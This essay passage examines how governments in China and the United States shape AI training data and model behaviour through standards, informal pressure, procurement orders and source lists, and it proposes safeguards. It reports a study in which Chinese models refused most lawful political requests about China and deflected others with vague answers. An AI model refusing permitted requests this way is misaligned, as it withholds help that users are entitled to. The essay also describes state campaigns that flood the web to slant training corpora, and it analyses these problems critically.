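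None of the 29 types covers who wrote a text or whether a government hid its role in it. A covert foreign campaign might count as "false and harmful information", but a Pravda article praising Chinese-Russian friendship would probably pass. If manipulation means hiding a government's role or suppressing competing texts, a company that follows this standard is helping its own government manipulate the corpus. China has clearly assigned the duty to protect training data, but that duty mainly protects the government's account of itself.

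The standard is also meant to stop companies from complying simply by making their models refuse sensitive questions. Companies have to test their models on at least 500 questions that a chatbot should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. In principle, a model that changes the subject whenever someone mentions the government should fail.

### Political limits in models' refusals

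However, models often do refuse. In a September 2026 study, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues asked four Chinese models, four American ones and two small open models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They wrote 216 requests in matched sets, changing only the names of the cities and the government, so one version might concern Beijing, another Washington and another an invented town.

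The Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the requests about China, but 24.0 percent of the same requests about a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those about invented places. For example, Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the names to Chinese cities, Kimi withheld the advice and directed the user to official channels.

The models also refused 59.7 percent of requests that involved organising people, compared with 32.6 percent of requests to express an opinion. This gap held even when the organising would support the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerate harsh criticism but remove posts that could bring a crowd together. The government has some use for criticism because it can learn from it which local officials are corrupt or which policies are failing.

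The models distinguished less than the censors did between criticising a government and trying to organise people. Across all three settings, they refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. Yet they could tell the difference when the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of answering them. The three models that did so without refusing correctly identified mere criticism 95.2 percent of the time.

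One explanation is that companies refuse more than the state requires because answering a forbidden question can get them into serious trouble, while refusing a permitted one rarely gets them into any. Liu and colleagues consider this plausible but don't claim that Chinese regulation caused the refusals, which could also come from ordinary safety tuning or slanted training data. The American models refused 22.9 percent of the requests about China and almost none of the others, so some refusals of China-related requests have nothing to do with Beijing's rules.

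The study didn't test how companies filter their training data. But a company that applies the 5 percent limit has the same incentive to be too cautious. Leaving out a doubtful newspaper does it almost no harm, while including one might delay a product launch.

### Persuasion and threats in the United States

American officials have no comparable power over training data, and the First Amendment would make it very hard for Congress to give it to them. The usual fear is jawboning, or informal pressure from officials. The Supreme Court decided two cases about it in 2024.

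Two states and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials in the case that became *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). During the pandemic and around elections, officials from the White House, the FBI, CISA and other agencies had talked regularly with platforms about false posts. The plaintiffs argued that the officials had pressured the platforms into censorship. An appeals court agreed, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed its decision by six votes to three. The majority found that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning that they hadn't shown the kind of injury that would entitle them to sue, so it didn't decide whether the officials had broken the law.

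A plaintiff would need evidence that a particular official had pressured a particular platform about a particular topic before the platform suppressed that plaintiff's posts on it, and that the same thing was likely to happen again soon. This was difficult because the platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had started doing so before most of their conversations with officials. Jill Hines, a healthcare activist, had the strongest case, but Facebook had begun restricting her before almost all of its contacts with the White House and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

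A writer whose pages disappeared from a training corpus would have a much harder time, since Hines at least knew which company had restricted her and roughly when.

NRA v. Vullo is more useful to potential victims because it explains what officials may not do. The National Rifle Association, the gun rights group, accused New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing insurers to stop working with it. The Supreme Court ruled that Vullo was "free to criticize the NRA" but couldn't threaten to use her powers against the insurers to suppress the NRA's views (Faegre Drinker, 2024). The decision was unanimous, but the Court was judging only whether the alleged conduct, if proven, would break the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Unanimous First Amendment Victory for the NRA (Represented by the ACLU)* traces the principle to a case from 1963. The American Civil Liberties Union represented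 the NRA despite having little sympathy for its politics, which suggests that lawyers widely accept the principle.

If CISA emailed an AI developer a list of 400 domains that it believes Russia runs, the email would probably be lawful under these rulings. So would a speech in which CISA's director criticised the developer for ignoring it. If the director hinted that regulators would treat the developer's next merger more favourably once the domains were gone, that would be the kind of threat the Court ruled out in Vullo. But an AI company may want government contracts, export licences and permits for power stations all at once, so an official who controls some of these may be able to pressure it without mentioning them.

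A 2026 settlement made a similar distinction. The Murthy plaintiffs continued their case after the Supreme Court's decision, and in March they agreed to a consent decree with the Trump administration. According to MTSU's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree* (2026), the decree bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA from threatening social media companies with punishment unless they suppress protected speech. It still lets these agencies provide information that companies are "free to use as they wish".

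That describes well how a warning about a propaganda site should work. But the decree covers only Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube, and it doesn't mention training data. It also doesn't bind the FBI or the intelligence agencies, which probably know the most about foreign operations.

### Accusations from both parties

Republicans see the Murthy case as proof of abuse under President Biden. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* describes "an extensive censorship campaign" and says the lawsuit uncovered more than 20,000 pages of documents about it. Three dissenting Supreme Court justices largely agreed. The Justice Department (2026) settled a related lawsuit, Berenson v. Biden, in May and said officials had encouraged the suppression of "wide swaths of protected speech".

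Critics of the Trump administration make the same complaint about its own conduct. Techdirt, a technology blog openly hostile to the administration, accuses Federal Communications Commission chair Brendan Carr of getting Jimmy Kimmel's television show temporarily taken off the air. It also reports that a court found a First Amendment violation after then-Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded that platforms remove groups and apps she disliked.

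Some of these accusations are better founded than others, and the majority in Murthy thought the platforms had often used their own judgement. But anyone designing a system for American training data should assume that people they distrust will run it about half the time.

The administration has also used the government's buying power, through an order President Trump signed in July 2025 on the AI models that federal agencies may buy. The White House's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) sets two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and tells developers not to deliberately encode partisan judgements in a model's answers. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the order's acknowledgement that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models sold privately. Trump was less restrained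 at the signing, where he spoke of "woke Marxist lunacy".

The order doesn't specify which websites a company must use. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office (OMB), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their policies so that new contracts would require compliance with the two principles. Agencies must also give their staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. ExecutiveGov reports that agencies may ask a supplier about pretraining and later tuning, and Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance bans no particular model.

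The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, nevertheless expects the order to promote censorship. Its worry is reasonable, because a company that sells one model to everyone might change the training data for all its customers to please the largest one. However, Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticises the guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves, so a company may be able to comply without changing much.

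A government is entitled to ask a supplier about its training data. But "ideological neutrality" is a poor test, because the officials who apply it work for a politician. They could instead ask which state-run sites the developer removed, and on whose advice. That question would be easier to answer and much harder to abuse.

### Pressure on organisations that rate sources

A developer that doesn't want to rely on a government list can buy ratings from a private company such as NewsGuard. But governments can pressure those companies too. In February 2026 NewsGuard sued the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the competition and consumer protection agency that had been investigating the company. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) blames the FTC's action on complaints from Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster unhappy with its score.

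That case isn't over. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that appeals judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the investigation and an FTC settlement over an advertising industry merger had caused the company. NewsGuard may have a better answer than the Murthy plaintiffs did, because the government made its demands directly to the company.

Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, has already won a preliminary injunction against the FTC. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found "retaliatory animus" behind the agency's investigation of the group, according to Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack* (2025).

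Researchers have also faced private lawsuits. In July 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana dismissed a suit that accused disinformation researchers of censorship, but the headline of Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026) argues that the suit had already succeeded in silencing people. Jankowicz told British MPs that some leading research groups had shut down and that others were wondering whether the work was worth the risk (*Written evidence submitted by Nina Jankowicz*).

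Jankowicz also gives figures that put the accusations in proportion. A project that monitored the 2020 election looked at 22 million tweets and flagged 2,890 that seemed to break Twitter's rules. Twitter took no action on nearly two-thirds of those. Jankowicz is not neutral, since she has been a target of these campaigns, but her figures are a fair reminder that flagging a tweet isn't the same as removing it.

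### The argument against state involvement

Opponents of a government role can point to how government lists grow. Latvia's list of pro-Russian sites came to include a loan-comparison site, and the EU's ban on Russian broadcasters expanded well beyond RT and Sputnik. In China, the State Administration for Market Regulation suggests that companies check content against a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update the library at least once a week.

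A growing list doesn't prove abuse, though. The Pravda network keeps adding sites, so a list that stayed the same length would soon be useless. Counting categories can mislead too. In an October 2023 draft of the Chinese rules, which CSET also translated, "illegal and unhealthy" covered 20 types of content. It now covers 29, but much of the new list concerns commercial and personal rights. It would be sensible to have each entry expire unless somebody renews it with fresh evidence. Renewal can still become a formality, as the EU has kept its supposedly temporary ban on RT since 2022.

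Opponents can also point out that mistakes are hard to see inside a model. Liu and colleagues observe that researchers can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who asked the question sees a refusal. Some refusals are also hard to recognize. In Chinese, the Chinese models deflected 23 percent of the political requests with vague or heavily qualified answers, compared with 2 percent in English. A gap in the training data is even less visible, because the model has slightly less information about a subject and nobody can tell why.

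This is true, but it applies equally to private filtering. Developers already discard most of the web without telling the publishers, and a newspaper is harmed as much when a quality filter removes it for its style as when an official removes it for its politics. So the objection is to secret filtering, whoever does it. Government involvement still makes it worse, because a government's errors will tend to favour the government, while a clumsy filter's errors don't consistently favour anyone.

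A third worry is that one official list would make all models alike. If five developers each wrongly exclude 1 percent of honest websites, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that a particular honest site is missing from all five corpora is one in 10 billion.

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000000001

That chance is one in ten billion, but it rises to one in a hundred if all five use the same list with the same error rate.

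Real developers are somewhere in between. Many of them start from the same Common Crawl archives, so doing without an official list doesn't guarantee variety. Still, the arithmetic is a strong reason to have several competing lists and let each developer decide how to use them. An official list could easily become the default. Tilde, for example, treated Latvia's list as a legal obligation when it probably wasn't one.

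The most serious objection to letting a government decide which data is legitimate is that it is often a party to the dispute. In his dissent in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), Justice Samuel Alito mentions that Facebook demoted posts suggesting that the Covid-19 virus had leaked from a laboratory. Governments had a stake in that question, and several US agencies have since judged a leak to be the more likely explanation, mostly with low confidence. If developers had removed every page about the theory in 2020 on official advice, a model trained that year would have wrongly presented the question as settled.

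People can check some facts whatever their politics, which partly answers the objection. For example, even a Russian sympathiser could use records and servers to check whether TigerWeb runs a website. Whether the virus came from a laboratory is a different kind of question, and no government should decide the answer for a language model. But officials also choose which websites to investigate, and that choice can be political even when every finding is accurate.

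A final objection to the whole argument is that leaving the matter alone favours the states that flood the web. Jankowicz argues that America's adversaries have noticed the dismantling of its defences, and cites the Pravda network as one example. A government that stays out to protect free speech is left with a corpus that other governments have already influenced, as Waight and colleagues found with Chinese state media.

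This shows that somebody should act, but not that a government should choose the data. The best evidence that a state can slant a model comes from countries where the state controls the media, so it would be odd to respond by giving another state control over the training data. The argument does justify sharing information. Free Press, an American advocacy group, said after the Murthy decision that officials should be able to give companies facts about foreign interference.

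### Which safeguards would help

The most important safeguard is to judge a source by its conduct and ownership, not its opinions. Under this rule, an agency could report that a foreign ministry secretly pays for a site, or that 150 sites under one owner copy the same articles, but not that a site is anti-Western or harms the national image. The rule would exclude most of China's political categories. It would also spare the many Russian pages that Tilde's topic filter removed. It can't stop officials from investigating only the operations that annoy them, so the other safeguards are still needed.

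Making the lists public would help publishers challenge them in court. The plaintiffs in Murthy failed largely because they couldn't connect specific officials to specific restrictions. A public entry would give the date, the agency and the reason. If developers also stated which lists they used, a publisher would have most of the evidence that Hines, one of those plaintiffs, lacked.

A publisher can't appeal a listing it doesn't know about, so the agency should notify the publisher unless doing so would expose a source. In the United States, Congress would probably have to create the right to appeal, since the courts may not hear the case otherwise. The Chinese standard requires complaint channels for users and copyright holders but doesn't specifically provide one for websites that developers exclude. A successful appeal can't change a model that has already been trained, so a disputed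 entry should probably have no effect until someone has reviewed it, at least for small-language sites.

Independent bodies are the usual answer to distrust of government, and a group of researchers from several countries would be more credible than CISA. But the FTC investigated NewsGuard and Media Matters even though both were independent. Media Matters won protection in court, but a nonprofit with three employees might not be able to afford the case. An independent body would need funding from several countries and a legal right to publish its findings without being punished. Having more than one such body would also reduce the risk that everyone repeats the same mistakes.

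Labelling is often better than deletion. When the Justice Department settled the Berenson case, Harmeet Dhillon, one of its senior officials, said that the proper remedy for speech one dislikes is "more speech". A label identifying RIA Novosti as an article's original source is more speech in a fairly literal sense. It keeps the article in the corpus and may help the model learn who is making the claim. A wrong label still does damage, but less than a wrong deletion. Labels don't deal with volume, so if a network publishes the same article on a hundred sites, the developer should also remove the duplicates.

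The last safeguard is to apply the same rule to allies' contractors, such as the Hanover Institute before it disclosed its Israeli funding. Governments are least likely to adopt this safeguard on their own. One solution is to let anyone nominate a site and require the body that keeps the list to publish its decision and reasons. If it listed a Russian front but rejected an Israeli one on the same evidence, it would have to explain why in public.
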